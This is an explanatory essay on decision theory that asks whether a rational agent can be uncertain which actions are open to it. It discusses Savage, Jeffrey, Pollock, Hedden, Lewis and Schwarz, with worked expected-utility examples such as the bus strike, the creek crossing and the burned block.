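# Should a Rational Agent Be Uncertain About Which Actions It Can Take?

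## Acts, options and what an agent can be unsure of

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, which may be a person, a company or a machine, should choose given what it believes and wants. In the standard theory, which Frank Ramsey sketched in 1926 and Leonard Savage put into its modern form in 1954, the agent works out how good each of its options would be on average and takes the best. Most of the theory concerns how to work this out. The options themselves are usually given in advance, as a list that the agent knows to be correct.

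Often the agent has no such list. For example, a robot in a dark storeroom may need to fetch a box from a high shelf. It may have parked too close to a wall to raise its arm, and it can't determine from its sensors whether it has. Its designers could include "raise the arm" among its options and assign a probability to that option's availability, meaning whether the robot can take it here and now. Or they could list sending the control signal to the arm as the option instead. The controller can always send the signal, so the robot would be certain of its options and uncertain only about what the arm will do.

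Both robots may hold the same opinion about the wall but compare different items, and much of the dispute is about whether that difference ever matters to what a robot should do. Schwarz (2020) grants in *Objects of Choice* that we can ignore the question as long as decision theory is only an abstract study of ready-made problems. But to predict what a particular agent will do, or to advise it, we must specify its options, because the same beliefs and desires can lead to different choices from different lists of options.

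### The decision table

*Decision Problems* (Bradley 2017) uses a small example to show how decision theory usually models a choice. Someone has an appointment and can walk or take the bus. Walking makes her a little late whatever happens. The bus gets her there early if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, and she has to buy a ticket.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | late, pays for a ticket (utility 0) | early, pays for a ticket (utility 3) |
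| Walk | a little late, no ticket (utility 1) | a little late, no ticket (utility 1) |

The rows are her options. The columns are states, which are ways the world might be that, together with her choice, determine what happens. The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility. Each cell holds an outcome and a number for its utility, which measures how much she values that outcome compared with the others.

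She also needs a credence for each column. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Expected utility theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, carries a commitment that a rational agent's credences behave like probabilities, so the credences in the columns add up to 1. The expected utility of an option $A$ is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the credence in each state $S_i$:

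$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i)\, U(\text{outcome of } A \text{ in } S_i)$$

If she thinks heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and walking scores 1, so she should take the bus. Walking is better if her credence in heavy traffic is above two-thirds.

This calculation assigns probabilities only to the columns, so the table has no place to record that the bus may not be running. It assumes that the agent knows its options. AI textbooks make the same assumption, and at least one states it explicitly. Poole and Mackworth (2023) list three assumptions behind decision theory for intelligent agents in *One-Off Decisions*, a section of their standard textbook. The first is that "Agents know what actions they can carry out." The other two are that each action has a probability distribution over outcomes and that utilities express the agent's preferences.

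Their worked example is a delivery robot that may slip and fall down some stairs. It can go the short way, with a 0.2 probability of an accident, or the long way, with a probability of 0.01. It can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. An accident on the short way with pads has a utility of 35, so the robot is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 35% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The same trip without an accident has a utility of 95. The short way with pads therefore has an expected utility of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, higher than the short way without pads (80.6), the long way without pads (79.2) and the long way with pads (74.55).

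The robot's choice of route changes the probability of an accident here, so the calculation uses the probability of an accident *given* the choice. This accounts for doubt about effects in some detail but leaves out doubt about which choices are available. The pads are certainly there to put on, and the long corridor is certainly open. Isaacs and Levinstein reject this idealisation in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*. They hold that agents are imperfectly reliable at identifying their available acts, as they are at identifying their own credences and utilities.

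### What an option is: Savage and Jeffrey

So far "take the bus" has been a label on a row. Savage gave one of the two standard accounts of what such a label stands for, and Richard Jeffrey gave the other a decade later.

For Savage an option is a function from states to outcomes, that is, a rule that assigns one outcome to each state. Taking the bus simply is the rule that pairs heavy traffic with arriving late and light traffic with arriving early. If $f$ is such a function, its expected utility is

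$$U(f) = \sum_i u(f(s_i))\, P(s_i)$$

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among such functions satisfy certain axioms, the preferences fix a unique set of credences and a scale of utilities. But the proof requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including ones that correspond to nothing anyone could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an "act" whose outcome is a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. A Savage agent ranks this act by how good it would be, but the ranking doesn't show whether the agent could do it.

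Savage's picture also requires the state to determine the outcome of each option in every respect the agent cares about. As Bradley points out, people choosing between walking and taking the bus have only a coarse idea of what either would lead to.

Jeffrey dropped the separation between acts, states and outcomes and treated all three as propositions, claims that can be true or false. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. The value of a proposition $p$ is an average over the different ways $p_i$ in which it could come true:

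$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p)$$

Here $P(p_i \mid p)$ is the agent's credence in $p_i$ on the supposition that $p$ is true. The agent no longer has to know what each act leads to in each state, since conditional credences are enough.

Part of Jeffrey's reason for the change concerns which acts are available. The woman with the appointment may think she can make it true that she arrives on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, but she would hardly think she can make it true that she arrives late if traffic is light and on time if it is heavy. Savage's framework contains both functions. Jeffrey wanted only those that fit the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. His theory therefore relies heavily on the idea of what an agent "can make true". Formally, a proposition about what the agent does looks like any other proposition, and only the agent's power to bring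 it about makes it an act. An agent may be unsure whether she has that power.

Schwarz, who works in Jeffrey's framework, uses an example to show why options differ from acts even when nothing prevents the agent from acting. Suppose that on a walk in the country you eat a berry from a shrub. The berry is a blueberry and the day is a Sunday, so your one act is an act of eating a berry, of eating a blueberry, and of eating a berry on a Sunday. But suppose you gave some credence to the berry's being a poisonous tutsan berry. Then "eat a blueberry" is a poor option to list, even though it truly describes what you did, because it assumes the berry is safe. "Eat a berry from this shrub" is better, since it leaves open what you were unsure about. An act is something an agent does in the world, while an option is an item the decision procedure compares, and its description has to suit what the agent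 knows.

### Five things to be unsure of

The bus passenger can be in doubt in at least five ways.

- She may not know which state is actual: is the traffic heavy this morning?
- She may not know what an act will cause. Even if she knew that the roads were clear, the bus could still break down on the way.
- She may not know whether an act is available. The drivers may be on strike, in which case there is no bus to take.
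- There may be acts she has not thought of. A hire bicycle stands round the corner, and it has never crossed her mind.
- She may not know what she will later choose. If the bus gets stuck, will she get off and walk, or sit there and hope?

A decision table can easily represent her doubt about traffic. The possible breakdown is harder to represent, because "light traffic" no longer determines the outcome. She can split that column into one for a sound engine and one for a faulty engine, or follow Jeffrey and use conditional credences.

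Bradley calls this difficulty "option uncertainty". He uses the term for cases in which an agent cannot assign a definite consequence to each option in each state, either because the world is not deterministic or because nobody can list all the relevant conditions. Despite its name, this is uncertainty about the effects of options, not about which options are available. An agent can be sure that she can board the bus and still be unsure what would happen if she did.

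Savage's definition closely connects doubt about effects with doubt about options. If taking the bus *is* a particular assignment of outcomes to states, then someone who does not know what follows from boarding in light traffic does not know which assignment she would be choosing. Her ignorance counts as doubt about the effects of a known option or as doubt about which options she has, depending on the definition.

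The strike is harder to handle. If she adds a third column for it, as she would for another feature of the environment, she has no outcome to put in the cell where the row "take the bus" meets the column "strike", because taking a bus that does not run has no outcome. If she leaves the cell blank, she cannot calculate the row's expected utility. She can instead rename the row "go to the stop and board if a bus comes". The outcome under a strike is then that she waits, gives up, walks, and arrives very late. Suppose this outcome has a utility of −2 and her credences are 0.4 for heavy traffic, 0.4 for light traffic and 0.2 for a strike. The renamed row scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.8, so walking, which still scores 1, now ranks higher.

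She has turned a doubt about availability into a doubt about effects by renaming the row, much as the storeroom robot's designers do when they list the signal instead of the movement. This may not work for every doubt about availability, and it certainly fails for the bicycle. She has no credence about whether she can ride it, not even a low one, so relabelling the rows she does have will not add it. Her later choice is awkward for a different reason, which is that it is up to her, unlike the traffic, but she cannot settle it now simply by picking a row.

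### The relevant sense of "can"

An agent that doubts whether an act is available doubts whether it *can* do it, and "can" has several senses. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) is a trained tennis player. When she is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the specific ability to serve, and serving is an option for her. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she has only the general ability, which is the skill she has trained. Similarly, the storeroom robot has the general ability to raise its arm because the arm works. If the wall pins the arm, the robot lacks the specific ability to raise it now, and only the specific ability matters for its current choice.

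Schwarz gives a more exact definition, based on the decisions available to an agent. A decision is available to her if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and she can do a thing if some available decision would bring it about that she does it. The definition refers to beliefs and desires because they determine whether a hiker goes left or right at a junction, whereas someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants. It also requires a decision, because otherwise an agent could do whatever some change in her state of mind would bring about. Believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia would then be something she can do, since there is a possible state of mind in which she believes it, even though nobody can adopt that belief just by deciding to.

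This requires no special freedom of the will, and it applies to a machine whose behaviour its makers can predict. It differs from the best-known philosophical analysis, on which someone can do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. Schwarz avoids that analysis partly because of familiar counterexamples and partly because he doesn't want to assume that every decision is a decision *to do* some nameable thing. He admits that his own version is vague in some cases. For example, it is unclear whether a desire to touch a spider counts as a possible variation in the desires of someone whose terror of spiders is bad enough.

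Under this definition, an agent can do something if one of the decisions open to her would cause it, even if she doesn't know which one. Suppose she knows that one of two berries in front of her is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but she can't tell them apart. She can eat the blueberry, because one of the decisions open to her would have that result, and she may even be certain that she can. But she is not in a position to include "eat the blueberry" among her options and choose it.

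The acts that an agent can perform in this sense depend on things like walls, strikes and muscles, so her list of options can include acts she cannot perform and omit acts she can. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B when they are really A and C, where B and C both have a higher expected utility than A. It would be odd to call her irrational for not doing C, which she does not know she can do, or to tell her to do B, which she cannot do. The only act that is both on her list and possible for her is A, which she rates below B.

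## Why acts that might be impossible distort expected utility

The bus strike left a blank cell in the passenger's decision table, so she could see that something was missing. If she uses Jeffrey's formula, she sees no gap, because the formula weights each outcome by her credence in it *given the act*. She can take the bus only if it is running, so her credence in a strike, given that she takes the bus, is zero, even if she thinks a strike is very likely. The score she gets for the bus therefore takes no account of the strike.

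### What the calculation leaves out

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, builds a counterexample to the standard theory from this gap. Someone is choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. He would enjoy the film more, but he can only get there by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. Suppose the film has a utility of 10, the evening at home 7, and an evening stranded at the bus stop 2. If "go to the film" is one of his options, its expected utility is

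$$EU(\text{go}) = 10 \times P(\text{film} \mid \text{go}) + 2 \times P(\text{stranded} \mid \text{go}) = 10 \times 1 + 2 \times 0 = 10$$

If the option is "go to the film", it scores 10, which beats the 7 for staying at home. If the option is "set out for the film", it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so he should stay at home. His beliefs and desires are the same in both calculations. "Go to the film" would still score 10 if he thought the chance of a strike was 99%, but setting out beats staying at home only if that chance is below 37.5%.

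The first calculation assumes that the agent can infallibly perform every act on the list, an assumption Pollock calls "action omnipotence." He observes that practical decision analysts avoid the problem by reformulating the decision so that the uncertainty is about the consequences of an attempt. He instead proposes keeping ordinary acts as the options and correcting the formula.

Pollock finds the same error in acts much simpler than a trip to the cinema, such as wiggling a finger. Someone offers you $10 if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 if you wiggle your right one, and you must choose now. Your right finger is paralysed, and you don't know whether the paralysis will have worn off by then. Expected utility is calculated on the assumption that you perform the act, so the right finger scores $100 and the left $10, however unlikely a recovery is. It is sensible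 to choose the right finger only if the chance of recovery is better than one in ten.

It is also not enough to exclude the acts that the agent can't in fact perform. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging, mid-thigh-deep creek. She can ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream, or turn back. She is able to ford the creek, but she seriously doubts that she is. Fording has the highest expected utility because she could then continue without a detour. Given that she fords the creek, the probability that she tries and fails is zero, so the calculation leaves out the danger that worries her most. Hedden denies that she ought to ford it. She is in no position to know that she can, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back, and we wouldn't predict that a rational person with her beliefs would wade in.

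An agent can also doubt whether she can perform an act because she doesn't know what an object is. The country walker of the last section can certainly put the berry in her mouth, but she doesn't know whether it is a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. Suppose her credence that it is poisonous is 0.9, and that eating a blueberry has a utility of 5, eating a tutsan berry −100 and eating nothing 0. "Eat a blueberry" has an expected utility of about 5, because eating a blueberry poisons nobody. "Eat a berry from this shrub" has an expected utility of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.5. Schwarz shows that causal decision theory doesn't help. It weights outcomes by what the agent thinks *would* happen if she performed the act, not by what the act would be evidence for. But supposing that she were to eat a blueberry still means supposing that she wouldn't be poisoned.

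In these examples the calculation omits a harm the agent might suffer. It can also favour an act because of good news that the act does nothing to bring about. Schwarz is nearly sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working, or that he is a brain in a vat and has no arms. He would hate either. Both possibilities have zero probability given that he raises his arms, since he can't raise them unless they work. Suppose he gives paralysis a credence of 0.01 and a utility of −1,000, and the effort of raising his arms has a utility of −1. Raising them then has an expected utility of −1. Not raising them has an expected utility of −10 or worse, since at least a 1% chance of paralysis remains. On this calculation he should raise his arms, but his wish not to be paralysed plainly gives him no reason to do so. If the option were something he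 could do even when paralysed, the 1% chance would count equally against doing it and not doing it, so the effort would decide against doing it.

### Lewis's definition and the light switch

A better definition of "option" might keep such items off the list. In a well-known 1981 definition, David Lewis starts with the propositions that an agent can make true by acting at will and keeps only the most specific, meaning those that the agent can't make true in any more detailed form. If these form a partition, so that they exclude one another and cover every possibility, they are the agent's options.

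Schwarz's *What are our options? (again)* tests this with the example of Bob, who has a button in front of him. Bob correctly suspects, but isn't certain, that it is a light switch. There are four possibilities.

| | The button is a light switch | The button is not a light switch |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | A1 | A2 |
| Bob does not press it | A3 | A4 |

Bob's options should be the two rows, pressing (A1 or A2) and not pressing (A3 or A4). But because the button is in fact a light switch, Bob can make A1 true at will by pressing it. A1 is more detailed than "Bob presses the button", so the broader proposition fails Lewis's test. "Bob does not press the button" fails for the same reason, because he can make A3 true. The partition must also cover A2 and A4, but Bob can't make true any proposition that lies wholly within their column, because he can't stop the button from being a light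 switch. The most detailed propositions he can make true therefore don't form a partition, and nothing qualifies as an option for him.

Hedden used the creek case against Lewis's definition, arguing that it makes fording the creek an option for Jane. Schwarz replies that it doesn't. Fording the creek more or less means trying to ford it and being strong enough. If that is one of Jane's options, her other options should also include the fact that she is strong enough, and then no option covers the possibility that she is too weak. So Lewis's definition is too strict rather than too permissive, and it also leaves Jane without options.

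The problem is general. If I can raise my hand, and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, then I can make it true that I raise my hand *and* Caesar crossed the Rubicon. By this reasoning, all my options entail every fact that I can't change. In *What are our options?*, Schwarz imagines a quiz show in which a contestant raises her hand to bet that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. If her option already includes the crossing, she can't lose the bet, so she should take it no matter how little Roman history she knows. Including the crossing would do no harm if she were certain of it. Lewis's definition goes wrong because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

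Schwarz's first repair was to forbid any option that entails a fact the agent can't change and isn't certain of. He later gave up a version of this rule because he thought it allowed the odd option of pressing the button if and only if it is a light switch (A1 or A4). A more basic problem is that the rule, taken literally, forbids even the option of pressing the button. "Bob presses the button" entails "Bob presses the button or it is a light switch", which is true whatever Bob does, and he isn't certain of it.

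### Five conditions on a list of options

In his later paper, Schwarz breaks the task into separate conditions. He doesn't claim to prove them, only that they are plausible.

- Ability: a proposition is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true.
- Cover: for anything the agent can make true, there is an option such that it would be true if she chose that option.
- Maximality: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.
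- Modal Certainty: a proposition is an option only if the agent's credence that she can make it true is 1.
- Deliberational Certainty: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally come to have credence 1 in it merely by making a decision.

Suppose a hiker at a junction can turn left or right. The Ability condition excludes flying from her options. Without that condition, flying might have the highest expected utility, and we would have to call her irrational for staying on the ground. The Cover condition requires her options to include both turns, because if they included only the left turn, she would not compare everything she can do.

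Maximality removes "raise a hand" from a list that already contains "raise my left hand" and "raise my right hand". Schwarz gives an example in which including a vague option causes a problem. Someone will reward you if you close your eyes unintentionally and punish you if you close them on purpose. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. Given that decision, if you did close them, it would most probably be by accident, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility because it makes the reward likely. But you can't get the reward by choosing to close them. Maximality removes "close my eyes" if the list also contains "close my eyes intentionally", but not if the list lacks that more specific option.

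Together, Ability, Cover and Maximality let us picture options as regions in the space of possibilities. Each act the agent can perform, described in full detail, occupies a tiny region. An option is a wider region around one of these, and options must not overlap. The three conditions don't settle how wide each option's region should be, which depends on what the agent knows.

Modal Certainty deals with most of the earlier cases. Jane isn't certain she can ford the creek, the walker isn't certain she can eat a blueberry, and Schwarz isn't certain he can raise his arms. It fails when the walker can't tell which of two berries is a blueberry and which is poisonous. She may be certain she can eat the blueberry, so "eat the blueberry" passes the test. Deliberational Certainty correctly excludes it, because she can't become certain that she will eat the blueberry just by making up her mind.

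Schwarz finds Deliberational Certainty somewhat better supported than Modal Certainty. Someone who knows that her arm works can decide to lift it and know, without watching, that it will go up. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called this "knowledge without observation". Brian Skyrms later built formal models of deliberation in which an agent who decides on an option becomes certain of it. Deliberational Certainty makes this a requirement, so anything an agent couldn't become certain of just by deciding isn't one of her options.

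### Must an agent be certain of its options?

A common argument for Modal Certainty is that decision theory is meant to identify what an agent should do in light of her beliefs and desires, so its recommendations shouldn't depend on facts she is unaware of. It seems to follow that she must be certain what her options are.

Schwarz doubts that it follows. On his account, the agent's viewpoint matters only in that some process inside her must in principle be able to apply the rules without direct access to facts about her surroundings. Her beliefs and desires meet this requirement even though a rational agent may be unsure what they are, so she may not need to be certain of her options either. She might need some knowledge of her options if she had to calculate every expected utility consciously, but real people don't do this whenever they face a choice, and Schwarz sees no reason why they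 should.

This doubt doesn't affect another argument for certainty, however. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, imagines two levers, each of which delivers $100 when you pull it. Lever *b* sometimes jams, and you can pull only one. If your options are "pull lever *a*" and "pull lever *b*", they have the same expected utility, so you may choose either. But obviously you should pull *a*, whether your credence that *b* will jam is 0.5 or only 0.01. The calculation ranks the options equally in both cases because it omits the risk of jamming entirely.

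Mullen's argument relies on how expected utility works, not on a view about what must be accessible to an agent. Schwarz accepts something close to it. He thinks it is wrong for the walker to disregard the possibility that the berry is poisonous as long as she gives it any credence, so it isn't enough for her to believe, or even to know in an everyday sense, that she can eat a blueberry. This makes the case for certainty stronger than the appeal to the agent's viewpoint suggests. But the practical stakes are often low. A 1% chance of jamming decides Mullen's example only because the levers are otherwise equally good. If *b* paid $110, it would be the better choice even with that risk. Schwarz likewise grants that we can usually treat "eat a berry from this shrub" as an option, although the walker can't be absolutely certain that her hand will move.

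### How the conditions conflict

The Ability condition conflicts with the idea that what an agent should do depends only on her beliefs and desires. Hedden gives Jane a double, Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires and also stands before a creek, but cannot ford it. If each woman's options are the things she can do, Jane ought to cross and Twin Jane ought to turn back, though neither can tell which of them she is. If both turned back, we would have to criticise Jane and approve of Twin Jane, although they had reasoned in the same way from the same beliefs.

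It doesn't help to count as options only the acts that an agent can perform *and* is certain she can perform. Mullen's counterexample has three levers. You can in fact pull *a* and *b* but not *c*, while you are certain that you can pull *b* and *c* but not *a*. Pulling *a* or *c* would be great, and pulling *b* would be terrible. On this view, *b* is your only option, so you ought to pull it. Mullen thinks there is no sense in which you ought to, since *a* and *c* are both better, and you can pull *a* and are certain that you can pull *c*.

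Certainty is also hard to achieve. The walker could have misleading evidence against anything she is supposed to be certain of, whether that she eats a berry or just that she moves her hand, and it would hardly be rational to bet her life on it. Many prominent Bayesians have suggested that nobody should have credence 1 in any claim that could have been false. If she must still be certain, she has to describe her options in ways that assume less and less about the world.

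But the Cover condition requires stronger descriptions. Schwarz uses Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture and the direction of his rifle to suit the wind, the quality of the rifle and much else, so in effect he is choosing among thousands of combinations of torque, or turning force, in his joints. To satisfy Cover, his list needs an option for each combination. He can be fairly sure of "Shoot at the target", but that description covers thousands of different acts, including many that would miss. "Set my joints to exactly these torques" distinguishes the acts, but he has no idea which torques he is using, so he couldn't become certain that it was true by deciding to shoot. Suppose we offered him a prize for choosing one precise combination. If that combination, under that description, were among his options, he would be irrational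 not to win the prize, and Schwarz thinks this is clearly wrong.

Schwarz argues that the marksman has voluntary control over how he aims, rather than merely choosing to aim while some process below the level of choice selects the torques. If he merely chose to aim, he would need only a handful of options and might be nearly certain that he could take them all. But when the wind picks up, he shifts the rifle, and we explain the shift by what he wants and what he believes about the wind, as we would explain any other choice. He need not think about it consciously, since decision theory concerns which option best fits his goals and information. Schwarz concedes that some aspects of the movement are not under voluntary control, but thinks that what the marksman does control is still much more fine-grained than "aim at the target".

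## Choosing between attempts or decisions instead of acts

The country walker can't be certain that her hand will move, let alone that it will close on a blueberry. Philosophers have long answered such doubts by saying that her options are, strictly, inner acts. On this view she chooses between trying to eat the berry and not trying, or between deciding to eat it and deciding to leave it, and any movement of her hand is a consequence. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, calls these inner acts "willings." He finds the idea in the moral philosophers W. D. Ross (1939) and H. A. Prichard (1949), and notes that it is popular among decision theorists such as Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich and James Joyce.

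Deciding to do something is different from trying to do it, as an example from Mullen shows. Mary secretly straps down Benny's right arm and then tells him to raise it. He intends to, so his nerves fire and the muscles in his arm contract a little, and he is surprised to find that his arm isn't in the air. According to the philosophers Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele, whose account Mullen finds congenial, these nerve firings and contractions are Benny's trying. His decision came earlier and caused them. If trying requires these bodily events, someone who doubts that her nerves work should doubt that she can try to raise her arm, though she may still be sure that she can decide to raise it.

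### From "ought implies can" to willing

We often judge what someone ought to do by the information she has, not by all the facts. A doctor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with her patient ought to examine him, even though starting the right treatment at once would be better given all the facts. Schwarz derives a puzzle about this kind of "ought" from three premises.

- What an agent ought to do depends only on her perspective. If two agents have the same perspective, the same verdict applies to both.
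- "Ought" implies "can." If Jones is lost in the woods and his phone has no battery left, it would be absurd to insist that he ought to consult the map on his phone.
- If an agent's perspective is enough to settle that she can do something, then her evidence entails that she can.

Suppose a doctor ought to give a certain drug. Her perspective alone must settle that she ought to give it, and since she can do whatever she ought to do, it must also settle that she can. Her evidence must therefore rule out every possibility in which she can't give the drug. It must also rule out that she can do something better, because a chess player can hardly be obliged to move her bishop if she could make a better move with her rook. But people are often unsure or mistaken about what they can do.

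One could escape by denying the premise that this "ought" implies "can," as some philosophers do. Schwarz objects that the implication would have to fail everywhere, not just in exotic cases. He looks instead at what the "ought" applies to, using a case Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a physician whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms without curing him. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. She ought to give drug A, although one of the other two would be better.

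Now suppose someone has secretly thrown away drug A and put drug C, the lethal one, in its packaging. Jill believes she can give drug A, but she can't. Schwarz no longer wants to say she ought to give drug A. He would say she ought to give the drug in drug A's packaging, which she can do. But if drug A were there and had an unknown side effect that made it worse than no treatment, he would still say Jill ought to give it.

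The swap seems to refute the premise about perspectives, because Jill's perspective is the same in both versions but the verdict differs. Schwarz replies that the verdict about the original version was too hasty. Even in that version, Jill's evidence leaves a small chance, say 0.01%, that drugs A and C have changed places, so she can't be certain which package she would have to open to give drug A. So in both versions she ought to give whichever drug is in drug A's packaging.

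But the package could be empty. Jill could also have undiagnosed epilepsy and be about to have a seizure that would stop her from opening anything. Her evidence doesn't rule this out, and if she is about to have a seizure, it isn't true that she ought to open the package. When we take that possibility seriously, she ought to *try* to open it. Schwarz concludes that from an agent's perspective we usually assess willings, whose availability is not in doubt.

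This conclusion fits badly with ordinary speech, since we say that Jill ought to give drug A and that a chess player ought to move the rook. Schwarz answers that we ignore far-fetched possibilities when we talk this way. While nobody has mentioned a possible swap, "Jill ought to give drug A" can be true of the original case, but it becomes false once someone does. If the swap has happened, the sentence is false whatever anyone is thinking about, because we may not ignore what is actually the case.

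Schwarz has a second argument for the same conclusion, which doesn't depend on "ought implies can." Jill knows that she can cure her patient, because one of B and C is the cure and she can give either. But "cure the patient" would be a terrible option for her list, because she couldn't become certain that she was curing him just by deciding to. "Eat the blueberry" has the same problem when the walker can't tell two berries apart. There is always some gap of this kind between deciding on an overt act and doing it. Schwarz suggests that there is no such gap for willings. He grants, though, that a power to will things infallibly sounds crazy when stated outright, and that someone could ask why there should be no gap between deciding to will and willing.

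### Hedden's three requirements

Hedden gives the most explicit argument for treating options as decisions. He thinks the "ought" that depends on an agent's beliefs has three purposes, which are to guide the agent, to provide a standard for criticising her, and to help us predict what a rational person will do. From these purposes he derives three requirements that anything must meet to be an option for an agent.

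1. She is able to do it.
2. She believes that she is able to do it.
3. It is also an option for any agent with the same beliefs and desires.

Hedden argues for the third using Jane and Twin Jane, the two hikers with identical minds of whom only Jane can cross her creek. If each woman's options were the things she can do, we would have to predict that Jane will wade in and that Twin Jane will go straight home. Hedden finds this bizarre. If two people in exactly the same state of mind behaved so differently, we would suspect that at least one of them was not in control of her actions.

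Hedden then shows why two other obvious definitions fail. If options are whatever an agent *believes* she can do, the twins have the same options, but a hiker who wrongly believes she can cross may be required to do the impossible. If options are instead the acts she *knows* she can do, the twins' options can again differ. Suppose both women are confident that they can cross, but only Jane is right. Jane knows that she can cross, while Twin Jane only believes it, so crossing is an option for Jane alone, and Twin Jane has no way of telling that it isn't one for her.

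Hedden defines an agent's options at time *t* as a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions of the form "S decides at *t ..." each of which she is able to make true. The set is maximal if it leaves out no decision that would exclude all the others. To keep the propositions from overlapping, Hedden reads "decides" as "decides only," so someone who decides to cross the creek and then camp has not, in this sense, decided to cross the creek. The pair "decides to cross" and "decides not to cross" is not maximal, because she might make a decision about something else altogether.

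Evaluating decisions instead of acts restores the danger that was missing from Jane's calculation. Suppose that getting across is worth 10, turning back 4, and being swept away −50. Jane thinks that if she decides to ford the creek, she has a 70% chance of getting across and a 30% chance of being swept away. "Ford the creek" has an expected value of 10, because anyone who fords the creek gets across. "Decide to ford the creek" has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−50) = −8, well below the 4 she would get by turning back.

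Whether decisions meet the three requirements depends on when someone is able to make one. Hedden uses an account from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, on which you can decide to do something as long as you don't believe that your decision would be ineffective. Twin Jane can then make exactly the decisions that Jane can, because they have the same beliefs. And if Jane knows what she believes, she can work out which decisions are open to her. Hedden thinks rival accounts would work equally well. Perhaps someone with a deep enough aversion to murder can't decide to commit it, but then the limit comes from her desires, which are also part of her mental state.

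### The burned block

Pollock once thought that we can always try to do a thing even when we can't do it, and that decision theory should therefore compare attempts. He changed his mind because of cases like this one. Someone shows you a wooden block, burns it up in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. You can't paint it, and Pollock holds that you can't even try, because nothing you could do would count as trying.

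Your belief that the block has burned, not the fire itself, stops you from trying to paint it. If the person only tricked you and the block is safe, somebody else could paint it, but you still can't try. If the block has burned but you think it is sitting in front of some paint sprayers, you can try to paint it by throwing the switch. Pollock's explanation is that, except with the simplest movements, trying to do something is trying to carry out a plan for doing it. You may be unable to try because you have no plan when the time comes, or because you have one but lack the paint or don't know which block in the pile is the right one.

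Someone who thinks our options are attempts can use Pollock's diagnosis in her defense. If your beliefs determine what you can try, then two people with the same beliefs can try the same things, and someone who knows her own mind can leave "try to paint the block" off her list if her beliefs prevent her from trying. Pollock answers that we always decide before we act, sometimes years before and sometimes seconds. What you can try will depend on your beliefs when you act, and you can't be certain now what those will be. This is a serious problem if the options are future attempts, but a less serious one for Hedden's view, on which an option is a decision the agent makes now.

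In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) answer more directly that you can try to do something without thinking success is possible. If you are certain that a brick wall won't fall however hard you push, you can still try to push it over, for exercise or to prove that it can't be done. You would not just be pretending to try. If the wall did fall, it would be strange to explain that you had only been acting as if you were trying, and a company that sells walls would be cheating its shareholders if its demonstrator only pretended to push.

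They also discuss someone who is asked to try to lift a rock while staying still. She may say that she doesn't know how to try. But if she is asked to lift it using only her mind, she will probably stare at the rock, screw up her face and imagine it rising. She could have tried all along but hadn't thought of a way. The same explanation would fit the burned block: you could try to paint it even though you believe it is gone, but you can't think what would count as trying.

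Holguín and Lederman then argue for a stronger claim, that trying is "agentially perfect." Something is agentially perfect if, necessarily, anyone who tries to do it does it and anyone who does it tries to. Thinking about Confucius may meet the first condition, since you must already have him in mind to try to think about him, but it fails the second, because you can think of him without trying. Trying meets both, they say, because to try to do something just is to try to try to do it. You can hardly reply "No, but I tried to try" when someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind.

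If Holguín and Lederman are right, there is no gap between trying to try and trying, which is what Schwarz's questioner wanted to know about. This would also block a regress. Suppose an option has to be something you can't fail to do if you try. If you could fail at the trying itself, you would need a further guarantee that you would succeed in trying, and so on. Holguín and Lederman say only that tryings have passed "an important and restrictive test for being options," not that everything one might try is an option.

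Their claim in fact meets only half of what Pollock demands. He calls an act infallibly performable if the agent is certain to succeed if she tries *and* is certain to be able to try:

$$P(A \mid \text{try } A) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{can try } A) = 1$$

When the act *A* is itself a trying, agential perfection secures the left-hand condition but, as Holguín and Lederman make clear, not the right-hand one. For example, if a prime number has more digits than there are atoms in the universe, you probably can't even try to prove that it is prime, because you can't get the number in mind. Pollock adds that Bayesians who allow no credence of 1 in such matters must conclude that no act is infallibly performable.

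The claim also depends on using "try" very broadly. Holguín and Lederman count someone as having tried to climb Everest if she bought plane tickets to Nepal and then had to cancel. That is a fair use of the word, but it makes "try to climb Everest" cover both buying tickets and setting out from base camp, which have very different expected utilities. The phrase is too coarse to describe an option for someone already on the mountain, much as "shoot at the target" was too coarse for the marksman. A defender can list more specific attempts, as long as the agent can tell them apart.

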